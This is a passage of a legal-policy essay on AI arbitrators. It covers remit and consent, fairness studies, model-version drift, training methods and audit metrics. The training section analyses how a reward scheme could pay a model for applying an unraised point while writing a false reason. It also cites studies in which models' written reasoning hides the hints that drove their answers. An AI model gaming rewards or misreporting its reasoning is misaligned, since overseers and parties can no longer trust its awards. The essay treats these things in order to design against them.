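If the parties choose the arbitrator's remit before a dispute arises, neither knows which remit will help it, so their shared choice is better evidence of what both consider fair. After a dispute arises, a builder that knows it missed the deadline will insist on a narrow remit, and an owner that suspects a problem with the builder's paperwork will want a wide one. An early choice is better evidence, however, only if both parties read the clause and could have changed it.

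A customer usually can't change a standard-form contract. The company that wrote it already knows its own defences, so it gains little from an arbitrator who looks for them and may lose if the arbitrator also looks for the customer's. It will probably choose to limit the arbitrator to the points the parties raise. The customer's signature then shows that they wanted the product, but hardly anything about how they wanted unraised points handled.

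Evans (2026), in *The Silicon Arbiter*, concludes that under the Federal Arbitration Act as it stands, American courts cannot enforce awards made with no human involvement, and suggests reforms that include rules on informed consent. Those rules should cover whether the AI considers only the points the parties raise. Telling a customer that "the AI will not tell you about a defence you have missed" would be more useful than a general notice that the company uses AI.

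### Silence and ignorance

Limiting an AI arbitrator to what the parties raised works well if parties usually leave issues out by choice, but people without lawyers often won't know what they are giving up. The American Arbitration Association's *Faster. Better. Smarter* reports that smaller companies and self-represented parties account for nearly 40% of the association's commercial and construction cases. Many small companies have lawyers, so the figure doesn't show how many parties go without one.

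People in real disputes seem to want help. *How Litigants Evaluate the Characteristics of Legal Procedures* surveyed 413 people in California, Oregon and Utah soon after their civil cases began. They preferred procedures that gave control to a third party, in particular one in which a lawyer would speak for them, and they least liked having to speak freely with the other side. This doesn't quite show that they want an arbitrator with a wide remit, because a lawyer looks for missed points on behalf of one client, while an arbitrator who does so may find one that helps the opponent.

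A party's ignorance of a point is a good reason to tell them about it, but not to decide it for them. A neutral question such as "Does either party rely on clause 14?" may mean nothing to an owner without a lawyer. If the arbitrator explains that the clause could let the owner refuse payment, the owner will understand, but the explanation will look like legal advice. An arbitration body could reduce this problem by writing a standard explanation for each common type of clause and sending it to both sides whenever the clause comes up, so that the arbitrator isn't choosing words to suit one party.

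### Experiments on control over the case

In the 1970s the psychologist John Thibaut and the law professor Laurens Walker ran experiments on which procedures people consider fair. Diamond and Zeisel describe them in a review of the pair's 1975 book. In one, participants faced a mock accusation of business espionage. The researchers led some to believe they were guilty and others that they were innocent, and told the rest nothing. They then used either an adversarial or an inquisitorial procedure and announced a verdict. Both participants and observers favoured the adversarial procedure. In another study, college students from the United States, England, France and Germany all preferred it too.

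A later experiment separated three features of adversarial procedure: having two lawyers instead of one, having a lawyer on the client's side, and letting the client choose the lawyer. Each raised participants' satisfaction by the same amount, but observers cared only about the number of lawyers.

In *Procedure*, LaTour, Houlden and colleagues asked 256 students, half in Chapel Hill and half in Hamburg, about 12 ways of settling an assault dispute. These ranged from a decision-maker with total control to bargaining between the parties alone. The students distinguished the procedures mainly by whether a third party controlled the decision. They tended to expect better decisions from procedures that they thought gave the parties more opportunity to present evidence.

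LaTour and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment that is relevant to consent given before a dispute. Participants who knew that the evidence favoured them wanted third-party control more than those who knew it was against them. Participants who had to choose before they knew which side they would be on preferred procedures that they believed favoured the disadvantaged side but also gave both sides some control and a chance to communicate. This gives some support to letting an arbitrator help a struggling party, as long as the other party can answer. But the disadvantaged side in the experiment had weaker evidence, which is different from having a strong case and no lawyer.

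Thibaut and Walker came closest to testing the effect of a judge's remit when they compared a very active judge with a very passive one in an adversarial trial. They expected participants to feel less in control with the active judge. Diamond and Zeisel report that the judge's level of activity made no difference to how just people thought the procedure was. An active judge doesn't necessarily raise new defences, but the result is some evidence that people don't object to a judge simply for being active.

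Thibaut and Walker thought their findings supported adversarial hearings for disputed federal disability benefits, which American judges now investigate themselves. Diamond and Zeisel objected that students may not represent other adults, and that the inquisitorial procedure in the experiments was sometimes a parody. In real European trials, the lawyers suggest most of the evidence and can question witnesses after the judge has finished. The experiments therefore show that people dislike an extreme loss of control, which is weak evidence against letting a judge add one point to those the parties raised.

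### How people rate AI judges

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022), in *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, tested whether people consider AI judges less fair than human judges. Each participant read about a man who lost a case. In the first study, he wanted a refund for a $2,500 camera, bail, or a lighter sentence. The second study used only the bail case. The researchers randomly varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether the man had a hearing, and whether the reasoning was interpretable, meaning that anyone could follow it like a flowchart and see how much each factor mattered. Participants rated the fairness of the procedure from 1 to 7.

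| Change | Effect on rating, first study (1,710 people) | Effect on rating, second study (5,086 people) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Algorithm instead of human | −0.466 | −0.578 |
| Hearing instead of no hearing | +0.297 | +0.287 |
| Interpretable instead of not interpretable | +0.305 | +0.295 |

The drop in ratings from using an algorithm did not differ significantly between the refund, bail and sentencing cases. A hearing and interpretable reasoning together raise ratings by about as much as using an algorithm lowers them, so an AI that offers both should be rated about the same as a human who offers neither.

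Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia also examined what explained the gap in the second study. Beliefs about accuracy accounted for 29% of it and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. Beliefs about whether the judge understood John's perspective accounted for 12%, and beliefs about whether John had a voice for only 2%. These percentages depend on the strong assumption that nothing else affected both the beliefs and the fairness ratings once the researchers had adjusted for trust in legal authorities. The researchers can't confirm this from the data.

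More recent experiments add a human reviewer. *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 7,651 participants that included arbitration. The fairness gap disappeared when a human consulted the algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say, even if the human barely reviewed the recommendation. The gap closed fully among white and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges* (2026), an experiment with 264 people, likewise found that people rated AI decisions as less fair but saw little difference between human decisions and joint ones.

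Attitudes to AI judges also vary between groups in ways that are hard to predict. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2024 American study that found a general aversion to AI judges but more approval among racial and ethnic minorities. That is compatible with the result for Black liberals, since someone can be reasonably open to AI judges and still doubt that a quick human check makes them fairer.

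The decision-maker may matter less to people who have something at stake. In *AI-Based Decision Making*, Esch, Fares and colleagues told 329 participants that either a human or an AI had assigned their university course topics. Participants' view of the decision depended on whether they liked their topic, not on who had assigned it. Course topics are very different from lawsuits, but the robot-court experiments couldn't test the effect of winning because John Smith lost in every version of his story.

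### What the experiments leave open

None of these experiments varied who raised the issues. In the camera case, both sides agreed that John should get a refund if the camera was damaged, and the story listed the two questions the arbitrator would decide. In the assault case, the researchers gave everyone the rule on self-defence. The studies of human review changed who decided and how carefully, but not what the decision was about.

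People value a hearing, so they would probably accept a new point more readily if both parties could answer it. They also care about thoroughness, which Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia measured by asking whether the decision-maker had considered all the relevant facts. An AI that noticed the lapsed licence and ignored it would probably score badly on that question if people found out. The public may therefore be more comfortable than American appeal courts with letting an arbitrator raise new points. A party who was winning until the arbitrator gave the other side a better argument would probably be the least likely to accept this, but nobody has surveyed parties in that position.

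Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by giving people the builder's file in four versions: the owner raises the deadline, the AI raises it and hears both sides, the AI uses it without telling the parties and the participant finds out later, or nobody mentions it during the case. Each participant would play the builder or the owner and have money at stake in the result.

Even good ratings would not be enough to justify a wide remit. Chen and Hermstrüwer's team warn of "human-washing", in which nominal human oversight makes a flawed process look legitimate. If a quick human check satisfies the public, it will do so even when the wide remit has shaped the draft award without anyone noticing. The American Arbitration Association says everyone "feels heard" with its system, but it said so during pilot testing and gave no survey results. Even parties who feel heard on every point they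 raised can lose on a point they never saw.

### Which side gets the help

An arbitrator must also treat the parties equally, and an AI could help one kind of party more often than another whether or not it raises points itself. Galanter, in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, gave the classic account of why people and companies that go to court repeatedly have an advantage over those that go once. These repeat players learn from each case and can rewrite their contracts before the next one. They are also less likely to miss a point, so they lose less when the arbitrator decides only what the parties raised.

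Suppose that a company has 1,000 disputes with customers under its own standard contract. The numbers are invented, but they show what matters.

| Useful points in the files | For the company | For the customers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total | 400 | 100 |
| Raised by the party itself | 380 | 40 |
| Left for the AI to raise | 20 | 60 |

The contract favours the company by four to one, yet an AI that raises everything helps the customers three times as often as the company. The company already finds 95% of the 400 points in its favour, which leaves 20 for the AI to raise. The customers find only 40% of their 100, which leaves 60. Full disclosure therefore won't necessarily help the drafter most, even when most of the contract's clauses favour the drafter. It would if the company were careless and found only 80% of its points, because the AI would then raise 80 for the company and 60 for the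 customers.

The result also depends on what the AI looks for, since a search for missed deadlines alone might help only the company. An operator that wants to be impartial should therefore make the AI search equally hard for points that help either side. The AI doesn't have to find the same number of points for each side or judge which party is weaker.

Knowledge of AI could become another advantage for repeat players. *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning* (2025) asks how to stop parties who understand AI from gaining an unfair advantage over those who don't. A company with hundreds of cases can work out which points the AI raises and which it overlooks, and choose its arguments accordingly, while a customer with one case can't. Publishing the list of points the AI searches for would remove much of that advantage.

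One of Thibaut and Walker's experiments suggests another risk. Before deciding a case, half of the participants heard about earlier cases in which similar conduct had usually been unlawful. All of them then received 50 facts, 25 supporting each side. The earlier cases influenced participants more when a single person presented all the facts than when opposing presenters did, according to Diamond and Zeisel. The American Arbitration Association's AI learned from more than 1,500 construction awards, according to Mayer Brown's *AI Arbitrators Have Now Arrived (At Least in Some Cases)!* (2025), so it may also begin with expectations about who usually wins. Human students are only a rough guide to how an AI behaves, but the result is a reason to have the parties argue any point that the AI finds for itself.

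### One model in thousands of cases

If an AI arbitrator has a habit of raising missed deadlines, it affects every case the AI handles, whereas a human arbitrator's habit affects only that arbitrator's cases, and parties can appoint someone else. Wolters Kluwer's *The New Arbitrator-Selection Problem in the Age of AI* reports an experiment with 99 real customer disputes from Lemon, a Latin American cryptocurrency exchange. Kleros, the company that ran it, sells dispute resolution by panels of human jurors, so it has a commercial interest in the comparison. Given identical instructions, ChatGPT 5.5 ruled for the customer in three cases and Claude Opus 4.7 in 14. The human jurors' results were closer to Claude's.

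A new version of the same model also changed the results. Claude Opus 4.8 agreed with Opus 4.7 in 88 of the 99 cases. Of the other 11, ten changed from a win for the customer to a win for the company, which raised the company's success rate from 86% to 95%. If each change had been equally likely to go either way, a split this lopsided would happen only about 1% of the time. Over 10,000 similar disputes, the company would win about 900 more.

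The newer version was stricter about the burden of proof. In one case, a customer disputed a charge of about $60 on a card that had been dormant since 2022, and Lemon had no authentication evidence linking the charge to the customer. The older version ruled for the customer. The newer one found Lemon's defence weak, but concluded that the charge fitted a data breach at another company better than a proven failure by Lemon. Wolters Kluwer doesn't mention whether Lemon had suggested such a breach. If it hadn't, the model supplied an explanation for Lemon that the customer never had a chance to answer.

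Fuller's work helps explain why this is more than many individual decisions. He imagined a court that finds a railway negligent for not building an underpass at one crossing. If that crossing is like all the others, the ruling implies that the railway should build underpasses along the whole line, and construction accidents might kill more people than the underpasses save. The injured person's lawsuit can't bring all of that before the court. Fuller called such problems polycentric and compared them to a spider's web, in which a pull on one strand changes the tension in all the others.

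An AI that raises every missed deadline creates a similar problem. Builders everywhere would have to send formal notices early, even to owners who would never have invoked the clause, and some would lose payment for good work. Those builders aren't parties to the case in which the AI first raises a deadline. Fuller thought only managerial direction and contract were suitable for problems too polycentric for a court. Published rules or the parties' agreement should therefore fix an AI arbitrator's remit, rather than leaving the model to work it out case by case.

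Damaška also distinguished strict hierarchies of officials from looser arrangements in which officials share authority. Private arbitrators have usually been closer to the looser kind. An AI service moves arbitration towards a hierarchy, even if the service only resolves private conflicts, because whoever configures the model can change how it handles every case at once.

Wolters Kluwer's article suggests using panels of several models so that their leanings average out. This should help when the models differ, as ChatGPT and Claude did, but not when they lean the same way. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 US federal judges had already decided in an earlier experiment. The judges were influenced by how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which was legally irrelevant, while GPT-4o followed precedent. A follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026),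 reported that other leading models also tended to follow the law and disregard such factors.

Following the law is normally a virtue in a judge, but a human arbitrator who felt sorry for an unpaid builder might overlook a missed deadline that neither party had raised. If a panel of strict models could decide the whole dispute, the models might all apply the deadline, and adding more of them would not make the panel more lenient.

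Changing the model also weakens the parties' consent. A builder and an owner who sign a contract today may not have a dispute for three years, and by then the service may use a model that raises different points. The service could keep the old model available, but that would also preserve its mistakes. A better solution would be to write the arbitrator's remit into the contract or the arbitration rules and require each new version to follow it.

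## Training an AI to notice a point without deciding on it

Rules that hold each new version of an AI arbitrator to the same remit are useful only if developers can build a model that follows them. A model that noticed only what the parties raised would be easy to keep within its remit, but it would miss points the arbitrator should raise with both sides, such as the builder's lapsed licence. So the model has to look for points that it may have to leave undecided.

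### The target behaviour

The model should detect each point the parties did not raise, classify it under the rule that governs the case, and then ignore it, notify both parties or refer it to the human arbitrator. The point should not affect the result unless the parties have had a chance to answer it.

This can be stated exactly. Let *F* be the builder's file, and let *F*\* be the same file except that the builder gave notice on time. If the rule tells the AI to ignore the deadline, then for every possible award

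*P*(award | *F*) = *P*(award | *F*\*)

The condition uses probabilities because a model can give different answers to the same file on different runs. It covers the findings on each issue as well as the total, so a model fails if it awards the right sum but gives the builder's evidence less weight because of the late notice.

If the AI notifies the parties of the point, the condition applies until they answer. After that, the award may depend on the deadline, but only on the basis of what the parties have argued and proved. If the AI instead refers the point to a human, the condition applies to the AI's draft, and the human receives the point separately.

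A model that disregards a point the parties didn't raise should still consider other evidence in the same document. If the builder's late notice lists the work the builder did, the model should use that list as evidence about the invoices and disregard the notice's date.

The correct response also depends on the rule, as the builder's file shows.

| Unraised point | No agreement about unraised points | Parties agreed to full disclosure |
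| --- | --- | --- |
| Invoices total $72,000 | Ignore | Notify both |
| Missed deadline, only a defence | Ignore | Notify both |
| Missed deadline, part of the builder's claim | Notify both | Notify both |
| Missed deadline, type unclear | Refer | Notify both |
| Lapsed licence | Notify both | Notify both |

A developer therefore has to give the model the governing rule as an input and train it on files where the same point calls for different responses, rather than just train it never to mention deadlines.

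Notifying the parties may involve more than naming a clause. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) compares a judge who privately runs a contract through a model to one who commissions an expert report that nobody can cross-examine. It recommends telling the parties beforehand which model, version, prompt and settings the judge will use, or giving the task to a neutral expert. Those details matter little if the parties can count the days themselves, but much more if the clause is ambiguous and the model supplied the reading that defeats the claim.

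### Why assistants volunteer points

Developers train general-purpose assistants to do almost the opposite. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, counts it as lying by omission to deliberately withhold information that would materially change a user's understanding. Models should be forthright, especially about anything a reasonable user might find surprising or consequential. If an owner uploads the contract and asks whether the builder has a good claim, the assistant should mention the missed deadline.

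That default suits an assistant with one user, but an arbitrator has two parties with opposite interests. Mentioning the deadline unprompted to help the owner could cost the builder $60,000.

Under the spec, only an explicit instruction can override the default, so calling the model an arbitrator may not be enough. The operator should spell out what the model must do with a point that nobody raised, and that it must not lie about such a point. If the human arbitrator asks whether the file contains other possible defences, the model can say that its instructions prevent it from answering, but it shouldn't claim to have found none.

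An example in the spec also shows the target behaviour on a small scale. A user asks the model to add type labels to a function that finds the smallest number in a list, but the function has a bug that makes it return zero for any list of positive numbers. The model should add the labels and leave the bug, which it wasn't asked to fix. It should tell the user about the bug in a chat, but not comment if its output goes straight into another program.

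Awards are harder to check than code, where anyone can compare the two versions of the function and see that the bug is still there. An award has no earlier version, so a missed deadline that neither party raised can tip a close finding about the defects without leaving a visible change.

OpenAI acknowledges that its released models don't fully follow the spec. It has since revised the spec, but its *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe the August update as mainly about teenagers, false premises, and models' capabilities and limits, not omissions.

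### Written instructions

The easiest method is to tell the model to decide only what the parties raised and disregard everything else. Researchers have tested similar instructions, with mixed results.

In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models grade 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5. In one condition, the prompt described the text as a revision and gave a prior score, picked at random from scores below the pass mark of 4. The prior score carried no information about the text, but seven of the eight models gave lower grades on average. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's grades fell by 0.7 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points, while Llama 3.1 8B showed no clear change.

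A warning to disregard this information did not reduce the total effect in the grading task where the researchers tried it. Asking for step-by-step reasoning didn't help either. In a separate experiment on a company's classification data, misleading information flipped about 10% of correct judgments to a wrong label, but the warning improved accuracy somewhat. An instruction may therefore help, but an operator can't assume so without testing it on their own model and task. A missed deadline is probably harder to disregard than a random score, because it is a good legal reason for the builder to lose.

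The most detailed attempt to change an AI's judicial behaviour through prompts is *Judge AI*, the war crimes experiment in which GPT-4o followed precedent while human judges responded to sympathy for the defendant. Posner and Saran ran the May 2024 release of GPT-4o 25 times on each of four versions of the case, varying the precedent and how sympathetic the defendant seemed. They then rewrote the prompt to see whether GPT-4o would decide more like the human judges.

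| Change to the prompt | Result |
| --- | --- |
| Predict how many of 25 judges would uphold the conviction | 17 or 18 in every version of the case |
| Consider how sympathetic the defendant is | No effect of sympathy, and the effect of precedent disappeared |
| Follow one of five judicial philosophies | Upheld the conviction every time |
| Assess the earlier ruling as a legal scholar | Both sympathy and precedent had an effect |
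| Imagine being a subject in a social science experiment | Precedent had an effect, sympathy did not |

The direct instruction to consider sympathy failed and also disrupted something that had been working. When told to decide as a legal realist, meaning a judge who looks beyond formal rules, GPT-4o discussed the social and political implications in its explanation but reached the same result as before. An operator could similarly read an award that sounds properly restrained and mistakenly conclude that the instruction had worked.

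The legal scholar prompt didn't mention sympathy, yet it was the only prompt under which sympathy affected GPT-4o's decisions, and GPT-4o's reasons never referred to it. According to the article, GPT-4o agreed more often with the conviction of the sympathetic defendant, the reverse of what the human judges did.

These results are only indirect evidence about unraised points. Posner and Saran wanted the model to use a factor that the law treats as irrelevant, whereas an AI arbitrator has to disregard one that the law may treat as decisive. *Silicon Formalism* suggests that developers may have given models a "rule-of-law guardrail". If so, models might also fail to follow an instruction to ignore a valid deadline, but Posner and Saran didn't test that.

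Posner and Saran repeated the basic experiment on newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Scout. Sympathy affected the decisions in four of the eight configurations that read the full documents, and in one of those four the effect was again reversed. They suspect that GPT-4o had missed subtle cues because it read summaries of the longest documents, but this is doubtful because the cues appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received in full. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the reversed effect at one randomness setting and no effect at another, so even a small configuration change is a reason to retest an instruction.

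### Locking the list and dividing the work

Software can enforce some limits that a model might not follow if they were only in its prompt. For example, the parties could approve a list of issues, which the software then locks. The model must give one ruling on each issue and quote a passage from the submissions to support every finding. A simple program can reject an award that contains an extra issue or a quotation that isn't in the submissions.

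The Polish procurement system in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* came close to this design. For each allegation it could decide, the system drafted a ruling that upheld, partly upheld or dismissed it. The reasons had to rely on provisions and facts the system had already extracted. According to the study, this requirement reduced the risk of invented reasoning. But the system could also add references to case law where appropriate, and these could introduce new legal points.

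A locked list stops the model from openly deciding an extra issue, but it doesn't ensure that the quoted passages produced the ruling. In *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), models listed the evidence for and against a claim before giving a verdict. Sometimes the evidence conflicted and a model chose a side anyway. In 27 of 58 such cases for one open-weight model and 13 of 37 for another, the model's own list already contained contrary evidence. The other models had higher rates. An AI arbitrator that had seen the lapsed licence could likewise decide every close question about the defects against the builder, and quote a genuine passage from the owner's submission each time.

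A stronger proposal is to keep the licence record away from the model that decides. One model, the spotter, would read the whole file and log any unraised points. Another, the decider, would receive only the approved issues and the material relevant to them. This proposal is untested and has several weak points.

The most practical problem with hiding a point from the decider is that the decider needs the contract. The deadline may be in the same clause as the payment terms, and blacking out the deadline would show the decider that something was there. Someone also has to choose which pages are relevant, and a bad choice could remove evidence that one side needs.

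The spotter's notes could influence the decider too. A label such as "possible bar to the claim, not raised" might work like the random scores in Kapetanovic's experiment. Even a neutral, true statement can have an effect. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), models caught fewer outdated documents when the prompt correctly stated that no replacement was on record. The same study cites evidence that models often ignore a wrong reference answer, so the effect depends on the task and how the information is presented.

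Running the decider first would prevent this, because it would finish its draft before the spotter started and the spotter's notes could not affect the draft. Software could run both on the day the submissions close, which would leave time to write to the parties.

The spotter also has to find missed points reliably. *TriBench-Ko* (2026) tested 13 models on Korean judicial tasks and found that they were worst at recognising when a statement left out something legally essential. GPT-5.4, the best model overall, scored 0.53 out of 1 on omissions and 0.93 on invented content. Newer models may do better, and judging whether a summary is complete is a somewhat different task from finding a missed defence. But if a developer worries only about the AI raising too much, it may miss the licence altogether.

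### What past awards can teach

The American Arbitration Association says it trained its AI Arbitrator on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with expert-labelled examples. The system also uses a structured library of legal prompts. Construction lawyers and arbitrators gave feedback during testing, and the association planned to benchmark draft awards against expert human judgment. At the launch, the association and its international division said that starting with a narrow class of cases had allowed them to test accuracy, oversight and transparency (AAA-ICDR, 2025).

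The announcements give no test results and don't specify what the experts labelled. They also don't make clear whether "trained" means fine-tuning (changing the model by training it further on chosen examples) or just putting past awards into its prompts.

Past awards are a sensible way to teach a model how arbitrators analyse construction disputes, but they are poor for teaching restraint because they rarely record what the arbitrator left out. An award may not mention a deadline because the arbitrator noticed it had been missed and deliberately left the point alone, because the arbitrator never read the clause, or because the contract had no deadline. The model can't learn from the award which of these happened.

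Arbitrators may also leave an issue undecided because they didn't need to decide it, even though the parties raised it. Lemos describes a study by Ole Kristian Fauchald of nearly 100 investment arbitration awards, in which tribunals tried to address every argument the parties raised but avoided issues that their other conclusions had made unnecessary.

Training on complete files as well as awards would help. The training data would then include many files in which neither party raised a deadline and the award didn't apply it. The model might learn not to apply unraised deadlines, whether or not the arbitrators had noticed them. But it would also learn not to mention lapsed licences, which it ought to raise.

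The model would also learn from arbitrators who relied on a point without saying so. Suppose that 150 of the 1,500 files contain a missed notice deadline that nobody raised, and that in 15 of them the arbitrator rejected the claim because of the deadline but gave another reason. Training on those 15 awards would teach the model to associate missed deadlines with losing, and to write a plausible explanation that doesn't mention the deadline.

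Posner and Saran gave a similar reason for not fine-tuning GPT-4o to imitate judges. The human judges' written reasons never mentioned sympathy, so published opinions were unlikely to teach the model to consider it. If the fine-tuned model did resemble the judges, it would more plausibly be because it had learned to associate types of case with results. An arbitration body should want to keep those associations out of its model.

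Expert labels could solve much of this if the experts read whole files, listed the points the parties hadn't raised, and marked the correct response under a stated rule. This would be slow and expensive, but an AI would probably learn more about restraint from even a few hundred labeled files than from thousands of awards alone.

### Paired examples

Another proposal is to train the model on sets of files that differ in a single respect. For the builder's deadline, if it is only a defence and the owner has not waived it, a set could look like this:

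| Builder's notice | Owner's position | Correct award |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Late | Invokes the deadline | Builder pays $15,000 |
| Late | Doesn't mention it | Owner pays $45,000 |
| On time | Doesn't mention it | Owner pays $45,000 |

The late notice changes the award only when the owner invokes the deadline. A model that gets all three right can't be relying on the date alone.

TriBench-Ko already uses paired files for testing. It changes a legally irrelevant detail, such as a person's gender or nationality, and gives credit only if the model answers correctly both times. Using pairs to *train* a model to stay within its remit is only a proposal so far.

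Good pairs are hard to write because realistic ones differ by more than one sentence. If the owner invokes the deadline, a real builder will respond, perhaps by describing a phone call in which the owner waived it. If the developer leaves out that response to keep the difference to one sentence, the model may learn that mentioning a deadline always defeats the claim.

The model might also learn a shortcut, such as applying the defence whenever the word "deadline" appears in the owner's submission. An owner who wrote "we paid the deposit before the deadline" would then win on a point it never made. Training on deadlines may not carry over to other defences, such as a cap on damages. The training set also needs files where the right response is a letter to both parties, or the model may learn to ignore every point the parties didn't raise.

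### What the reward pays for

Developers can also train a model by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's drafts and training makes high-scoring drafts more likely. The difficulty is deciding what to reward. The argument below is based on incentives rather than experimental results.

Suppose the grader gives one point if the award matches an expert's answer, and subtracts one if the reasons rely on a point that no party raised. The expert applied all the relevant law to the file, including the deadline, and concluded that the builder should lose.

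| What the model does with the deadline | Matches the expert | Penalty | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ignores it | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Applies it openly | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Applies it but gives another reason | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Applies it and attributes it to the owner | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Both drafts that score a point are dishonest. The grader could sometimes catch the false attribution by checking the owner's submission. But if the owner had written "this claim comes far too late", the model could quote that sentence and still credit the owner with a defence it hadn't made.

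The obvious fix is to define the correct outcome as the one the arbitrator should reach within the remit, so that the expert's answer becomes "owner pays $45,000". An AI that ignores the deadline then scores a point, and one that relies on it without saying so scores nothing.

This doesn't remove the problem, because an unraised fact can help the model predict the right answer on an issue the parties raised. Suppose half of the builders in the training files are unlicensed. Experts who consider only the parties' evidence find defects in 60% of the unlicensed builders' cases and 40% of the others. If the model can't otherwise tell who is right, guessing from the licence makes it correct 60% of the time instead of 50%. Training then rewards the model for counting the lapsed licence against the builder, even though every expert kept within the remit.

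To discourage the model from relying on the licence record in its finding about the defects, the developer could grade files in pairs that differ only in that record. The model would be rewarded only if its finding was correct in both files. This would penalise reliance only on the kinds of facts that the developer had thought to vary.

### Whether written reasons show the influence

Most of the evidence suggests that a model's written reasoning doesn't reliably show what produced its answer, which makes all of this harder. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers inserted an answer into the question. The models usually chose that answer and wrote a justification for it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the inserted answer about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) cites cases where models denied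 seeing a hint that had demonstrably shaped their answers.

Reasoning can also stay much the same when the answer changes. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) compared what models wrote when they gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions. Once statements about what the answer was based on were removed, the reasoning was 96% as similar as when the answers agreed. GPT-4o's reasoning, however, did change. For most of the models, a sensible discussion of the evidence would therefore reveal little about why one side won.

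*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026), however, cites findings that written reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to complete the task, although models sometimes keep writing long after they have settled on an answer. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes a study in which models trained to reason were substantially more faithful than others, but that study tested only one kind of hint on multiple-choice questions.

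To apply the deadline, a model has to find the clause, find the date of the notice and count the days, so the deadline is more likely to appear in its written reasoning than an inserted answer is. But a strong model may not need to write down such a simple calculation. Thinking less of a builder for being unlicensed takes no calculation, so that may not appear in the reasoning either.

A developer should therefore read the model's working but not penalise the model for mentioning unraised points there. A penalty would teach the model to leave the deadline out of its working, whether or not the deadline still affected the award. It would be better to give the model a separate log for such points and penalise it only if they enter the draft. Even then, an honest log entry about the deadline wouldn't prove that the deadline had no effect on the award. To check, someone has to change the date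 of the notice and run the model again.

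## Auditing whether decisions stay within the case

Changing the date of the builder's notice and rerunning the model can show that the date influenced the decision even though the written award doesn't mention it. An auditor can count other breaches by comparing the award with the submissions, because in those the arbitrator rules on something nobody raised or fails to rule on something a party did raise.

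### Excess and omission

Let *R* be the set of points the parties raised and *D* the set of points the arbitrator decided. Two rates show how far apart the sets are (the vertical bars mean "the number of points"):

excess = |*D* not in *R*| / |*D*|

omission = |*R* not in *D*| / |*R*|

Excess corresponds to *ultra petita* and omission to *infra petita*. Suppose the builder claims on five invoices and the owner alleges three defects, making eight raised points. The arbitrator rules on all five invoices and two of the defects, and also on the missed deadline and the lapsed licence, which neither party raised. Two of the nine decided points were not raised, so excess is 2/9, or 22%. The arbitrator left one of the eight raised points undecided, so omission is 1/8, or 12.5%.

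An operator should publish both rates, because it is easy to improve one at the expense of the other: an AI will rarely omit anything if it rules on everything in the file, and will rarely go too far if it rules on very little. The auditor also has to compare the sums awarded with the sums requested, since an arbitrator who ruled only on the eight raised points could still award the builder more than it requested.

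The rates mean little for a single case, since one missed issue out of three would give an omission rate of 33%. Pooling the points from many cases makes more sense. Even then, a missed deadline worth $60,000 counts the same as a defect worth $500, so the auditor should also report how many awards would have been different without the errors.

Some points these formulas count are not breaches. If the arbitrator asked both sides about the licence and the owner then relied on it, the licence belongs in *R*. The auditor should therefore draw up *R* from everything the parties filed before submissions closed, including their answers to the arbitrator's questions. If neither side relied on the licence but the licensing law protects the public, the arbitrator may have been right to decide the point anyway.

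Proper omissions are probably more common than improper ones. For example, the owner may withdraw a complaint about a defect once the builder has fixed it. If the builder can't prove that it did the work, the arbitrator has no reason to decide how much interest is due on the invoices.

The Polish procurement system in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* gave each allegation a status. It kept withdrawn allegations on record but marked them inactive, and it marked an allegation as satisfied if the public body had accepted it. If crucial facts were missing or contradictory, it marked the allegation undecidable, to distinguish a gap in the file from a bad argument. With labels like these, an auditor can check why a decision left something out instead of having to guess.

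The labels can be wrong, though. The researchers tested models on yes-or-no questions about the formal side of 101 cases. GPT-4.1 averaged 97.3 out of 100, but scored only 89.8 on whether something, such as a withdrawal, meant the case no longer needed a full judgment. That was the hardest question for every model except Bielik.

### Disagreement about what the parties raised

Both rates depend on how the auditor reads the submissions. If the owner had written "this claim comes far too late" without citing the contract, lawyers might have disagreed about whether that raised the deadline. They can also disagree about whether three complaints about defects are three points or one.

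| How the auditor counts | Raised | Decided | In both | Excess | Omission |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Far too late" does not raise the deadline | 8 | 9 | 7 | 22% | 12.5% |
| "Far too late" does raise it | 9 | 9 | 8 | 11% | 11% |
| It does not, and the defects are one point | 6 | 8 | 6 | 25% | 0% |

The award is the same in every row. The figures in the last row no longer show the defect that the arbitrator missed, because a ruling on two defects counts as a ruling on "the defects".

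The Singapore courts cut back the award in *CAJ v CAI* because of a defence raised late, but an auditor who counted that defence as raised would find no excess. *R* should therefore include only points that a party raised in time for the other side to answer.

Lawyers can agree closely when they check an AI's answer against a list of issues. In *Evaluating Legal Reasoning Traces with Legal Issue Tree Rubrics* (Lee, On and colleagues, 2025), two groups of Korean lawyers checked which issues from a court judgment an AI's answer had covered, and whether the AI had got them right. On 44 problems, the groups' scores had an agreement of 0.87, where 1 is perfect and 0.67 is the usual minimum. But the lawyers were given the list and didn't have to extract the issues from the parties' submissions, which is harder when a submission uses a phrase like "far too late".

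It would be sensible to have two lawyers draw up *R* separately and to publish how often they disagree. They would work without seeing the award, because a lawyer who has read it knows which interpretation would clear the arbitrator.

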